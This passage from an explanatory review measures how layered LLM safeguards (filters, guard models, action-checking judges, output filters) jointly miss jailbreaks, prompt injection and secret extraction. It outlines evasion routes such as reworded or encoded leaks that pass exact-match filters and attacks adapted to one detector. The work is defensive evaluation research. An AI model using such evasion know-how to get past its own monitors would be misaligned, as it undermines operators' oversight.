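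Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals to the two safeguards that change how Vicuna replies. In the stack, the priming prompt makes the model more likely to refuse, and the aggregator gives that model altered copies of the message. The model might answer a harmless request under either change alone but refuse it under both. This explanation is plausible and fits the six-layer stack, which refused 82 per cent of the matched requests without the guard. But they did not test it directly by measuring false refusals for the priming prompt and aggregator as a pair.

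The guard model alone let through 3 per cent of the genetic search's attempts and refused 26 per cent of the matched requests. Adding the other six layers made no measurable difference to how many of those attacks got through, but more than tripled the refusals of matched requests. The priming prompt's effect against the rewriting model might have justified some of the extra refusals, but there is no result for that attack on the full stack.

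These rates do not predict how many ordinary customers the shop would turn away, because both sets of harmless requests resemble harmful ones and are unusually hard to classify. At its threshold, the middle probe blocked about 2 per cent of ordinary instructions but 26 per cent of the matched requests.

### How reliable the measurements are

Small differences in these results can come from the grading. A language model graded each reply, and its verdict changed 4.7 per cent of the time when it graded the same reply twice. Alotaibi and Ahmed reduced this problem by taking the majority of five judgements. The grader also declined to judge 240 of 8,003 replies. Counting those as failed attacks would have lowered the attack success rates against most safeguards by 7 to 9 points, so they used a second grader, which judged 167 of the 240 to be harmful.

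Taking a majority vote removes random variation but not a grader's consistent mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that even averaging several different graders did not produce scores that clearly matched human ratings of replies from Llama-3.1-8B.

 

One of the authors also labelled 618 replies without seeing the grader's verdicts, most of them difficult cases for the grader. The author labelled 494 as harmful, while the automated grading labelled 402 as harmful, so the published success rates may be too low. With the author's labels, the baseline moved from 0.62 to 0.59 and none of the 15 pairs exceeded it, so the main conclusion about φ stands. The difference between 3 and 74 per cent for the guard model is far too large for grading errors to explain.

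Comparisons with other studies are less reliable. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested Vicuna, Llama-2 and a newer model with attacks translated into less common languages. The success rate was 96 per cent when they counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7 per cent when a language model judged whether the reply was specific and convincing.

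The chat model's replies varied too. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent 700 prompts again with the same safeguards, 6.3 per cent of the replies changed, although the model was set to always choose the most likely token. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains why. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions can slightly change the total, and that order depends on which other prompts are in the same batch. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply then changes as well.

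The study covers only two small models from 2023, single-message attacks, and one order of the layers, and it does not cover prompt injection. Karne's results suggest that detectors around newer models also share misses, since 15 of 21 pairs missed the same requests more often than they would if their misses were independent. But Karne tested reworded requests rather than an attacker who adapts to the detectors, so those results do not show how a current stack would perform against the attacks used here.

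Alotaibi and Ahmed tested Llama-2 to see whether the findings hold for a model with stronger safety training, but many of its figures were too unstable to use. With no safeguard, the genetic search succeeded on only about 15 of 100 goals, so different results on a few goals could change φ a great deal. The three baseline values were 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17. If they had used only the first, they would have reported that no pair exceeded the baseline, which would have appeared to confirm the result on Vicuna. The average of all three was 0.30, and eight pairs exceeded it.

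The seven-layer stack on Llama-2 stopped all 300 attempts, but it also refused all 500 harmless requests. Llama-2 alone had refused half of the matched requests. The six-layer stack still allowed a comparison. Against it, 6.3 per cent of attempts succeeded, compared with 5.3 per cent against the best single layer and an estimate of 1.3 per cent for the stack. Luck in the searches could also account for much of the gap between the estimate and the result, because repeated searches agreed even less on Llama-2 than on Vicuna.

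Safeguards that almost never fail leave too few failures to correlate, so this method reveals least about the most effective stacks. An experimenter can check beforehand whether a chat model is suitable by running the attack and the harmless requests on it without safeguards. If almost no attacks succeed, or the model refuses almost every harmless request, adding the safeguards will not produce a useful comparison.

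## Do layers built in different ways miss different attacks?

Designers of stacked defences often assume that layers built in different ways miss different attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards that work in very different ways, but most blocked so few attacks that the results could not show whether this is true.

Layers built in different ways may still miss the same attacks. Strigini (2007), in *Achieving effective diversity between redundant software-based components*, explains that engineers can choose to build two components with different methods or tools, but this protects the system only to the extent that the components fail on different inputs. Strigini found neither a mathematical basis nor enough experimental evidence for trusting that more varied faults lead to more varied failures, since one difficult input can expose two unrelated faults. Finding out requires running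 both layers on the same attacks and counting what both miss.

### A set of rules and four language models

Yang did this in October 2026 for layers that check each of an agent's actions before it runs. Operators often use such checks because an agent can delete a database in one step. One of Yang's five layers was a set of 174 rules, each a pattern that matches text in the proposed action. The other four were language models (GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) that read the action and returned a verdict. Yang calls these models judges, but they are layers of defence and do not grade the results.

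All five layers checked the same 1,119 actions, of which 560 were labelled as dangerous enough to block. The actions came from three collections written in advance, and no attacker adjusted them to get past the layers. The results therefore do not show what a determined attacker could achieve.

The rule layer missed 13.4 per cent of the dangerous actions and Opus missed 10.5 per cent. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss about 1.4 per cent, or 8 actions. They both missed 7, or 1.3 per cent. Haiku also missed 10.5 per cent, so if its misses were unrelated to those of Opus, both would miss about 1.1 per cent, or 6 actions. They both missed 29, or 5.2 per cent. Adding the rule layer to Opus would thus have caught many more dangerous actions than adding Haiku, even though the rule layer missed more on its own.

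### Multiplication-equivalent layers

To compare pairs whose layers differ in accuracy, Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of multiplication-equivalent layers. This is the number of independent, equally accurate layers that would have the same joint miss rate. Each of these imaginary layers has the geometric mean of the real layers' miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product:

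multiplication-equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the miss rates)

Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 actions, so the geometric mean of their miss rates is 0.105. Both missed 29 of the 560, so their joint miss rate is 0.052. The logarithm of the joint miss rate is −2.96 and that of the geometric mean is −2.25, and dividing the first by the second gives 1.32. For the rule layer and Opus, the geometric mean is 0.119 and the joint miss rate is 0.0125, so the ratio is 2.06. This is slightly more than 2 because they shared slightly fewer misses than they would if their misses were independent.

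Two layers can score well above 1 even if one of them is useless. Suppose one layer misses 1 per cent of attacks, the other misses 50 per cent, and every attack that gets past the better layer also gets past the worse one. The joint miss rate is 1 per cent and the geometric mean is 7.1 per cent, so the pair counts as 1.74 layers although the weaker layer stops nothing extra. Yang therefore reports a floor beside each count, which is the value the pair would have if its misses overlapped completely:

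floor = ln(lowest miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the miss rates)

A high count also doesn't mean that few attacks get through. Two independent layers that each miss half of all attacks count as 2, but a quarter of attacks get past both.

The layers could also return "review", meaning that a person should decide. The figures so far count that result as a catch. Yang's stricter scoring, which the table uses, counts it as a miss, because the action has not been stopped unless somebody is there to review it.

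| Two layers | Both miss, if independent | Both missed | Equivalent layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus and Sonnet | 12 | 53 | 1.22 | 1.15 |
| Haiku and Opus | 8 | 35 | 1.32 | 1.05 |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 11 | 32 | 1.44 | 1.17 |
| Rules and Haiku | 11 | 14 | 1.86 | 1.01 |
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 8 | 10 | 1.88 | 1.08 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 15 | 14 | 2.03 | 1.09 |
| Rules and Opus | 8 | 7 | 2.09 | 1.06 |

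The three judge pairs that the table leaves out also counted as between 1.22 and 1.44 layers. Adding more judges helped only a little. All four together counted as 1.65 layers and missed 19 actions, more than any pairing of the rule layer with a single judge missed.

Using judges from different companies made little difference. Yang also ran a DeepSeek model on two of the three collections. Each pairing of it with another judge counted as between 1.26 and 1.34 layers, while its pairing with the rule layer counted as 1.83. Yang estimates that shared difficulty accounts for 32 to 62 per cent of the judges' overlap, depending on the scoring and the measure of difficulty.

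The contrast held when the models changed. In the main experiment, an older version of Opus had answered 50 of the 112 batches, although Yang had requested the newer one. Yang then collected the Claude verdicts again, fixing the exact model version for every call. This run used an older version of Sonnet, which missed 31 actions instead of 107. The judge pairs still counted as 1.20 to 1.37 layers and the rule-plus-judge pairs as 1.88 to 2.18, so the contrast was much more stable than the individual layers' miss rates.

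### Why this is not proof of independence

Yang does not claim that the rule layer and the judges fail independently, and the data could not support it. With only 7 shared misses, the true joint miss rate of the rule layer and Opus could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.6 per cent. Yang also tested four pairings of the rule layer with a judge for independence, which required evidence that a miss by the rule layer at most doubled or halved the odds of a miss by the judge. No pair passed after correction for multiple tests. For the rule layer and GPT-5.5, the data were compatible with anything from a threefold reduction in the odds to a tenfold increase.

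The close match with multiplication also depends on combining the three collections. The rule layer missed about 6 per cent of the dangerous actions in two of them and 52.9 per cent (46 of 87) in the third, which covers areas, such as cloud accounts, that the layer's rules were not written for. Yang had developed the rule layer, tuned it on one of the first two collections and patched it after failures on the other.

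The judges did unusually well on the unfamiliar collection, where none missed more than 4 of the 87 when a request for review counted as a catch. As in the earlier example of two layers whose easy and hard halves are swapped, this makes the layers look more complementary overall than they are within any one collection. When Yang compared actions only with others from the same collection, each judge's estimated odds of missing an action were between 1.7 and 4 times as high if the rule layer had also missed it. Chance could explain each increase, but the results do not support the idea that the failures are unrelated.

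A test on another team's benchmark of 558 risky pieces of code gave weaker results, and every layer missed most of them. Yang places each pair of layers on a scale from 0, where their misses overlap completely, to 1, where their misses are independent. The rule-plus-judge pairs scored between 0.43 and 0.49 on this benchmark, compared with at least 0.86 in the main experiment. Pairs of judges scored between 0.11 and 0.19. A judge's misses still overlapped less with the rule layer's than with another judge's, but by a smaller margin than in the main experiment.

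The results depended heavily on whether a request for review counted as a catch or a miss. GPT-5.5 asked for review on 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, more than any other layer. Counting those requests as catches gives it a miss rate of 1.4 per cent, by far the best of any judge. The rate rises to an ordinary 9.8 per cent if they count as misses. An operator with nobody to review the requests would clearly overestimate GPT-5.5 by counting them as catches. Yang says the choice of scoring reversed five conclusions, but that is too strong for some of them, since the apparent advantage of adding a judge from another company only halved.

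Yang also says the correlations between judges are similar in size to those between the seven safeguards in an earlier version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's study. That comparison no longer holds, because Alotaibi and Ahmed have since found that the results of repeated attacks on a model with no safeguard correlate about as strongly. This doesn't affect Yang's own measurements, because all the layers judged the same actions.

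Two layers that miss different attacks may still block the same harmless actions. The rule layer and the DeepSeek judge each wrongly flagged 17 of 246 harmless actions. Both flagged 6 of the same actions, compared with about 1 expected if their errors were independent. Most of these 6 were ordinary commands that resemble attempts to probe a system or copy data out of it. Six cases are too few to generalise from, but an operator can't assume that misses and false alarms overlap to the same degree.

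### Antivirus engines and other conventional detectors

Researchers measured this kind of overlap in antivirus products long before anyone used language models as safeguards. In *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines*, Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues (2009) submitted 1,599 malicious programs to 32 antivirus engines every day for about a month. The programs had attacked a network of decoy computers in 2008. No single engine caught every program every day, but 91 of the 496 possible pairs did (18 per cent), and 163 pairs (33 per cent) did better than the best single engine.

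Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) analysed the same data in *Diversity for Security*, but left out the six weakest engines, which no sensible administrator would have chosen. Almost 25 per cent of the remaining pairs and 52 per cent of groups of three caught everything. All these engines worked in broadly the same way, by looking for signatures of known malicious programs, so adding a layer can help even if it uses the same mechanism as the others.

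These results do not mean that the engines failed independently. Each of the 14 best engines missed fewer than 0.6 per cent of submissions, so two of them would rarely miss the same one by chance. Judging by the miss rates that Gashi and colleagues report, more than 60 of the 91 pairs of these engines should have caught every submission if their misses were independent, but only 46 did.

The benefit also varied between samples. *Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products?* (Cukier, Gashi and colleagues, 2013) repeated the experiment with 922 malicious programs from August 2012 and the best 35 of 42 engines. Fewer than 12 per cent of pairs and fewer than 24 per cent of groups of three caught every program, about half the earlier shares. In the 2008 data, no program got past more than 14 engines on the same day, but in 2012 some got past as many as 31. Both the engines and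 the malware had changed, so the comparison cannot show which was responsible for the difference.

*Correlation Of Detection Failures* (Frei, 2013), a report by the testing company NSS Labs, provides the clearest evidence that commercial products share failures. It covers tests of 37 products, including firewalls, intrusion prevention systems (which block attacks on a network) and antivirus software for individual computers, against exploits, which are attacks on known weaknesses in other software. Only 3 per cent of 606 pairs of products caught every exploit.

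| Type of product | Average miss rate, one product | Two products, if independent | Two products, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewalls and intrusion prevention | 5.8% | about 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Antivirus for individual computers | 45.4% | about 21% | 26.0% |

By Yang's formula, each type of pair counts as about 1.7 layers, though this is only an approximation because it is calculated from averages. That is higher than the figure for Yang's judge pairs but lower than it would be for two independent layers.

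Frei found that products of different types also missed the same exploits more often than independence predicts, and suggests that this is because most vendors rely on the same sources of information about new threats. Frei did not test this explanation, but it is plausible. A firewall and an antivirus program may inspect different things, but both will miss an exploit that neither vendor has heard of. The shop's filter and guard model could have the same problem if their developers relied on the same public collection of attacks.

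Products of different types are harder to test on the same attacks, because an email filter reads messages and an antivirus program reads files. Boggs, Du and Stolfo, in *Measuring Drive-by Download Defense in Depth*, solved this by following each attack from beginning to end. They used deliberately vulnerable machines to open links from junk email, and for each infection they kept the email, the web addresses, the network traffic and the malicious file. They could then give each product the part it was built to inspect. In five and a half weeks they collected 1,463 infections, which they sorted into 36 groups by the similarity of the emails. They counted a product as catching a group only if it detected every attack in it.

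The best antivirus engine caught 29 of the 36 groups, and the best domain reputation service, which checks web addresses against a list of suspicious sites, caught 22. If their misses were independent, 2.7 groups would be expected to get past both, and 3 did. The two tools were about as close to independent as Yang's rule layer and judges were, but with only 36 groups, moderate correlation in either direction could have given the same result.

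Boggs and colleagues compared every pair of more than 40 products and found, on average, slightly more overlap than would be expected if the products were independent, though some pairs overlapped less. About three-quarters of the pairs were two antivirus engines, so the average mostly reflects similar products.

*Assessing the Security Benefits of Defence in Depth* (Algaith, 2019) compared nine set-ups of intrusion detection systems on attacks against three web applications. Combinations of systems that work in different ways detected considerably more attacks, with a smaller increase in false alarms. Layers that work in different ways therefore often complement each other, but how much depends on the products and the attacks.

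### What an added layer contributes

An operator who already has a stack needs to know whether a new layer would stop attacks that the existing ones miss, and how many. *ALDR* (2011) proposes measuring a set of products by the share of attacks that at least one of them detects. The value of a new product is then the increase in that share, which can be zero even if the product detects many attacks on its own.

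In Yang's data, the three Claude judges all missed the same 32 dangerous actions under the strict scoring. Adding GPT-5.5 would have caught 13 of these, and adding the rule layer would have caught 28. Yet GPT-5.5 missed only 9.8 per cent of all dangerous actions on its own, while the rule layer missed 13.9 per cent.

Yang repeated this comparison for each of the four ways to choose three of the four judges and added up the results, so an action can count more than once in the last column.

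| Added layer | Misses on its own | Extra catches, four stacks combined |
|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rule layer with extra rules for cloud systems | 11.1% | 86 |
| A fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| A simple blocklist of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The extra cloud rules reduced the rule layer's misses by 20 per cent but caught nothing that had been getting through the stack. Nearly all of the newly caught actions came from the unfamiliar collection, and all four judges had already caught every one of those. The rules would have helped an operator with no judges but not one with three. Yang rightly treats this as one example and does not conclude that extra rules are always redundant.

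The same rules made the rule layer look less independent of the judges. On the unfamiliar collection, the rule layer and Opus fell from 2.05 equivalent layers to 1.88, although the number of actions that both missed stayed at one. The rule layer now missed fewer actions, so that shared miss made up a larger proportion of its misses. A fall in the number of equivalent layers therefore does not necessarily mean that a stack has become weaker.

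The blocklist shows that even a very inaccurate layer can contribute something. Gashi and colleagues found more striking examples among antivirus engines. Each of the six weakest engines missed at least 22.8 per cent of submissions on average, but 11 of the 84 pairs that combined one of these with one of the 14 best caught every submission. The best engines missed so few that a weak partner could sometimes catch the rest. Of the 15 pairs made up of two weak engines, 14 still missed more than a tenth of submissions. In some other pairs, the weaker engine missed everything the better one missed, so adding it caught nothing more.

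A layer's accuracy still limits how much it can add. Even if the rule layer's misses on the unfamiliar collection were independent of a judge's, more than half of the actions that got past the judge would also get past the rules.

Boggs and colleagues looked for products to stop the three groups of attacks that got past both the antivirus engine and the domain reputation service. Snort, a network intrusion detector, caught two of the three, and SpamAssassin, an email filter, caught all three. SpamAssassin had an advantage because every attack in the experiment had arrived as junk email.

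## Do tests of single defences always flatter the stack?

Most of the evidence so far suggests that separate tests make a stack look better than it is, as they did with the six-layer stack that Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked. But separate tests can also make a stack look worse, and an operator who overlooks this may discard layers that fail alone but work well together.

### Three combined defences for image classifiers

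An early test of combined defences came from image recognition. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether several weak defences could make a strong one. They attacked three combinations, with full knowledge of the classifier and of every defence around it:

- Feature squeezing runs the classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and flags the image if the results differ too much.
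- An ensemble of specialists adds 20 classifiers, each trained on only some of the categories, to a general one. Disagreement among them is a sign of an attack.
- The third combination flags an image if any one of three separately published detectors does.

The designers of the first two had chosen parts that would make up for each other's weaknesses. Feature squeezing had correctly classified 99.74 per cent of images as attacks or harmless, but the attacks in that test were not designed to evade it.

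All three combinations failed on every image that He and colleagues tried, so the useful measure is how much the attackers had to change the image. They measured this distortion as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its pixels, with each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. An undefended classifier of handwritten digits gave a wrong answer after an average distortion of 1.38, equivalent to turning about two of the image's 784 pixels from black to white.

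| Average distortion needed | No defence | Fewer colours | Smoothing | Feature squeezing (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.38 | 3.86 | 1.57 | 4.76 |
| Small colour photographs | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.205 | 0.601 |

He and colleagues conclude that combining weak defences adds little. Their results on photographs fit this conclusion, since feature squeezing did worse than colour reduction alone. On the digits, feature squeezing reached 4.76, more than the 4.05 obtained by adding the two separate increases to 1.38. But 4.76 is still equivalent to changing only about 23 pixels completely.

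The result for photographs probably reflects the attack on colour reduction more than the combination. That attack was poor, so it made colour reduction look stronger than it was. To get past feature squeezing, an image has to produce nearly the same wrong answer with and without colour reduction, so most such images would probably beat colour reduction alone too. The search against colour reduction must have missed them. It had little to guide it, because small changes to an image often disappear when the colours are rounded.

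The specialists raised the distortion an attack needed on digits from 1.38 to 2.50, and the three detectors raised it from 0.11 to 0.18 on a different photograph classifier. He and colleagues suggest that the detectors added little because images that fool one often fool the others. Of the images built to beat the first detector, 96 per cent also beat the third, but only 43 per cent beat the second. In a test that reused those images, the combination would have stopped at least 57 per cent of them, but an attack on all three detectors at once succeeded every time.

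Tests of later combinations had similar problems. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) warns that published results can be misleading for defences that apply many random changes to an image, because standard attacks cannot work properly through some of those changes. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes a defence that combined several techniques and scored well against AutoAttack, but not against an attack adapted to it.

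*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar example with language models. A pipeline of safeguards stopped an existing attack on every harmful request, but failed on 71 per cent of them when the attack was designed for pipelines. Testing a whole stack can therefore still overrate it if the attack was designed for something else.

### Weak layers that held together

The opposite error appears in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. Deep, Emmons and colleagues tried to extract secrets from a chatbot running on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters switched off. The chatbot's configuration text contained three secrets, including a database access ID. The attacker, an agent running on the same model, sent ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds and built on its most successful attempts.

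Each response received a score between 0 and 1. It earned 0.30 for each secret it contained, 0.10 for the chatbot's persona name, and 0.05 for each passage of at least seven consecutive words from the configuration text. Deep and colleagues counted any score above zero as a leak, and treated 0.9, the score for giving away all three secrets, as critical. Apart from a chatbot with no defence, they tested eight configurations:

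| Defence | Rounds until a critical leak |
|---|---|
| Screening of incoming messages | 39 |
| Security rules in the configuration text | 49 |
| Markers separating the user's message from instructions | 84 |
| Instructions ranked above the user's message | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter | None in 500 |
| All six defences | None in 500 |
| All except the output filter | None in 500 |

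Each of the first five defences failed badly on its own. Four of them rely on the chat model to protect itself, which Deep and colleagues see as the main weakness. But the defence that screens incoming messages with a list of patterns and a separate classifier failed soonest.

The five defences together performed much better than these results suggest. Only 23 of 5,000 attempts against the combination leaked anything, and the worst score was 0.10. A single secret scores 0.30, so no response contained one. The longest-lasting of the five defences, tested alone, had leaked on 3.8 per cent of attempts by round 277, about eight times the combined rate. A likely reason is that a message written to get past one layer often fails against another, though Deep and colleagues did not test this.

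Combining the defences may only have delayed a serious leak. When the single defences failed, they did so suddenly, with scores staying near zero for a long period and then jumping to at least 0.9 in one round. The defence with security rules at both ends of the prompt had a worst score of 0.05 after 25 rounds and 0.95 by the end. One campaign of 500 rounds without a serious leak from the five-layer stack therefore cannot rule out a similar jump later, or in a second campaign.

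Several of the paper's authors work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company's product. That interest is a reason to be cautious about the paper's findings on how badly untested defences fail, but less so about its good result for the five layers together.

### Leaks that the scoring could not count

Deep and colleagues call the output filter the only defence that held. They ran the filter alone and the full stack three times each, and report no leaks in 15,000 attempts. Six runs of 5,000 attempts would make 30,000, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

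This result follows almost automatically from the design. The filter blocks responses that contain text from the configuration, and the scorer counts a leak only when it finds such text, so the filter should already have blocked anything the scorer could count. A reworded or encoded secret could pass the filter and still score zero. The attacker used the same score to choose which attempts to develop, so it had little reason to pursue such leaks.

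Deep and colleagues acknowledge the problem when discussing future work. They say that both the filter and the scorer miss paraphrases and indirect disclosure, that encoded responses can evade them, and that a further check on meaning could help. They also describe how attacks on other defences revealed something about a secret without the model writing it out. But they report the zero in the abstract and conclusion without this qualification.

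Other research suggests that the gap matters. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023) tested a filter that checked for five-word sequences from the configuration text. The filter stopped all word-for-word extraction from GPT-4 and two other models, but attackers could still extract the text in altered form. The filter worked best on the smallest model, which was poor at following an attacker's instructions, so it would probably protect a more capable model less well. *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents* (2026) found the same weakness in exact-match filters used to protect agents.

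Exact matching is also a poor way to score responses. In *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026), a study of privacy leaks from agents, exact matching missed 12 of 100 responses that people had labelled as disclosing sensitive content.

The scoring problem affects the result for the five layers without the output filter less. Deep and colleagues used the same scorer for each layer alone, and it found plenty of secrets there. Without an output filter, the attacker had no need to disguise them. The true number of leaks may be higher than 23, but the contrast between five failures and one much better result probably remains.

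### When people try to get the password

Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, avoided the problem of matching text by counting an attack as successful only if the attacker recovered the secret. Their data come from an online game, run by the security company Lakera, in which players try to extract a password from a chatbot. Players could decode a disguised answer themselves and type in the password.

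One level combined a weak instruction to protect the password with a check for forbidden text in the player's message and the reply. Players beat it in 34 to 59 per cent of sessions, depending on the model and the chatbot's task. Deep and colleagues used a different filter, but this result is further reason to doubt that matching text is enough.

The final level combined the text check with two defences from other levels: a language model that looked for malicious behaviour and a longer set of protective instructions. Everyone who reached it had already beaten all three separately. Pfister and colleagues report that only 2.9 to 6.4 per cent of those players beat the combination, depending on the task. As in Deep and colleagues' experiment, success against each defence alone poorly predicted success against the combination.

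Those percentages may exaggerate the benefit, because they appear to include players who stopped before trying the final level. In the results by session, players beat the combination in 0 to 42 per cent of sessions and the longer instructions alone in 1 to 42 per cent. The combination stopped players in a larger share of sessions than those instructions did in only three of the nine pairings of model and task. But that comparison may be unfair to the combination, since only players who had beaten every earlier level could face it. We therefore can't tell from these data exactly how much the extra layers added.

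### Errors in both directions in one study

Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions*, tested seven defences singly and in two combinations, so their results allow a rough comparison between the combinations' measured performance and predictions from the single tests. They tried to get chatbots to reveal their instructions or accompanying documents, with two messages per conversation. With no defence, the second message succeeded 82.2 per cent of the time on seven closed models and 92.7 per cent on three open ones.

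The predictions below multiply the proportional effects of the separate defences, as in the earlier example where two defences each halved the success rate.

| Models | Defences combined | Predicted attack success | Measured attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Five | 25% | 30.2% |
| Closed | All seven | 13% | 5.3% |
| Open | Five | 86% | 93.7% |
| Open | All seven | 55% | 59.8% |

Multiplying the results of the separate tests made three of the combinations look better than they were and one look worse. These predictions use averages over several models, so the smaller differences mean little. But the seven defences on closed models let through less than half as many attacks as predicted.

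The first five defences change the wording or layout of the prompt. On closed models, all five together did barely better than the best one alone, an instruction to treat the text as confidential, which let 32.0 per cent of attacks succeed. Of the other two, one makes the chatbot reply in a fixed format, and the other has a second model rewrite the user's message before the chatbot reads it. Rewriting may make the attack easier for the other defences to handle, which would explain why all seven together did so well on closed models. Agarwal and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it would have to account for the poorer result on open models.

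### Attacks adapted to one detector

Another way to test whether layers support each other is to adapt attacks to one layer and then send them through the whole stack. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) did this with prompt-shield, an open-source program that Munirathinam maintains. The program scans text for prompt injection with 34 detectors, one of which looks for sudden changes in writing style and ignores texts too short to analyse reliably.

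This detector caught all 20 attacks when they were surrounded by ordinary text. Munirathinam then removed the surrounding text, which made the inputs too short for the detector, and it caught none. The full program still caught all 20. It caught 14 when its semantic classifier, a trained model that classifies text by its meaning, was switched off.

The other detectors clearly made up for the one that failed, but the adaptation did nothing to evade them, because shortening a text does not hide the attack from a classifier or a search for suspicious phrases. In a separate test, Munirathinam reworded attacks to avoid the vocabulary that another detector recognises, which cut that detector's catches from 19 of 20 to none. Rewording would also have been a harder test for the phrase searches, but Munirathinam did not run the reworded attacks through the full program.

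Munirathinam calls the evaluation preliminary, warns against reading 20 out of 20 as evidence that the stack is unbeatable, and says that a full test would need an attacker who targets each layer in turn. Munirathinam also reports a weaker result on 50 artificial business documents, 30 of which contained disguised instructions. With the semantic classifier off, the program caught 22 of the 30 and wrongly flagged 2 of the 20 harmless documents.

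### What decides the direction of the error

Whether a test overrates or underrates a stack depends largely on which defences the attack was designed to beat. If researchers test each layer with attacks that ignore it, the layers score too well, and so does any stack judged by those scores. Feature squeezing got its 99.74 per cent from this kind of test. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found the same problem in defences for agents. Some that did well against fixed attacks let through up to 50 per cent of adaptive ones.

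If researchers instead attack each layer until it breaks, the results can make the stack look too weak. Each of these attacks only has to beat one layer, but an attacker facing the stack needs a single input that beats them all. When He and colleagues attacked the three detectors together, they found such an input for every image. In 500 rounds against the five layers, Deep and colleagues' attacker found no input that extracted a secret. Every part failed on its own in both cases, so researchers could not have predicted this difference from the separate tests.

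How the scores are combined matters too. For Deep and colleagues' five layers, it was too pessimistic to assume that a stack falls whenever each of its layers does. Alotaibi and Ahmed's estimate for six layers was too optimistic because it counted a goal as reached only if every separate search had succeeded.

When one strong layer stops nearly every attack, separate and combined tests will tend to give similar results, because both mostly measure that layer. Munirathinam's semantic classifier flagged all 20 of the shortened attacks, so the program would have scored 20 out of 20 whatever the other detectors did. A close match between the classifier's score and the program's would therefore be little evidence of how well the other detectors work, or of how the program would handle an attack that the classifier misses.

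## What evidence would support a claim about a particular stack?

Suppose the shop wants to claim that its chatbot stops at least 99 per cent of attacks. To make the claim testable, the shop has to name the layers and their order, the chat model, the kinds of attack, and the number of tries an attacker gets. The table lists the evidence it could collect, starting with the weakest.

| Evidence | The most the shop could claim |
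|---|---|
| Each layer's miss rate on the same attacks | The share of these attacks that gets past every layer lies in a certain range |
| A record of which attacks each layer missed | The exact share of these attacks that every layer misses |
| Runs with layers added and removed | What each layer contributes against these attacks, and whether layers help or hinder each other |
| Attacks designed to beat the whole stack | How often an attacker with this knowledge and budget succeeds |
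| Harmless requests sent to the whole stack | How many customers the stack turns away |
| The same tests with other chat models and attack families | How far the results depend on the model and the attack |

Tests on harmless requests do not strengthen the claim about attacks, but they show what the protection costs.

### Keeping a record of each attack

If the shop records which attacks each layer missed, it can count the attacks that every layer missed instead of calculating a range. For layers that only block, it can use the same record to count how many of the tested attacks would get past any subset of the layers, without another run.

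The shop can't take this record from its live logs, because the guard model never receives messages that the filter has blocked. In the test, every layer has to judge every attack. The shop should also set its thresholds using messages that aren't in the test. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, recommends this separation for experiments in general.

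If a layer rewrites the message or changes how the chat model replies, separate verdicts are not enough, and the shop has to run the layers together.

### A factorial experiment with two layers

A full factorial experiment tests every combination of its factors, which here are the layers, so two layers that can each be on or off give four set-ups. Suppose the shop sends 200 attacks to each:

| Set-up | Successful attacks, out of 200 | Success rate |
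|---|---|---|
| Neither layer | 160 | 80% |
| Filter only | 80 | 40% |
| Guard model only | 60 | 30% |
| Both | 40 | 20% |

A layer's main effect is the average change it makes across the settings of the other layer. The filter lowers attack success by 40 percentage points when the guard model is off and by 10 when it is on, so its main effect is a reduction of 25 points. The guard model lowers attack success by 50 points when the filter is off and by 20 when it is on, so its main effect is a reduction of 35 points. The interaction is the difference between a layer's two reductions, which is 30 points for either layer.

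The shop needs a confidence interval to see how much of this could be chance. If each set-up faced different attacks, each success rate p has a variance of p(1 − p)/200, and the four variances add up to 0.00385. The square root of that sum is the standard error, 6.2 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate gives a 95 per cent interval of about 18 to 42 points for the interaction. The main effects are averages of two changes, so their intervals are half as wide. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the main effects would take four times as many attacks.

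The same data are much less conclusive if the shop multiplies the effects instead of adding them. Multiplying predicts an attack success rate of 15 per cent with both layers. The measured 20 per cent is 1.33 times as high, but the 95 per cent interval for that ratio runs from 0.90 to 1.98. The shop can say that the guard model removes fewer attacks once the filter is on, but not that the pair does worse than multiplication predicts.

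Sending the same 200 attacks to all four set-ups would be better. If both layers only block attacks, an interaction of 30 points then means that 60 of the attacks would succeed with no defence, but each layer alone would stop them. The interval for this share is about 24% to 36%, roughly half as wide as before.

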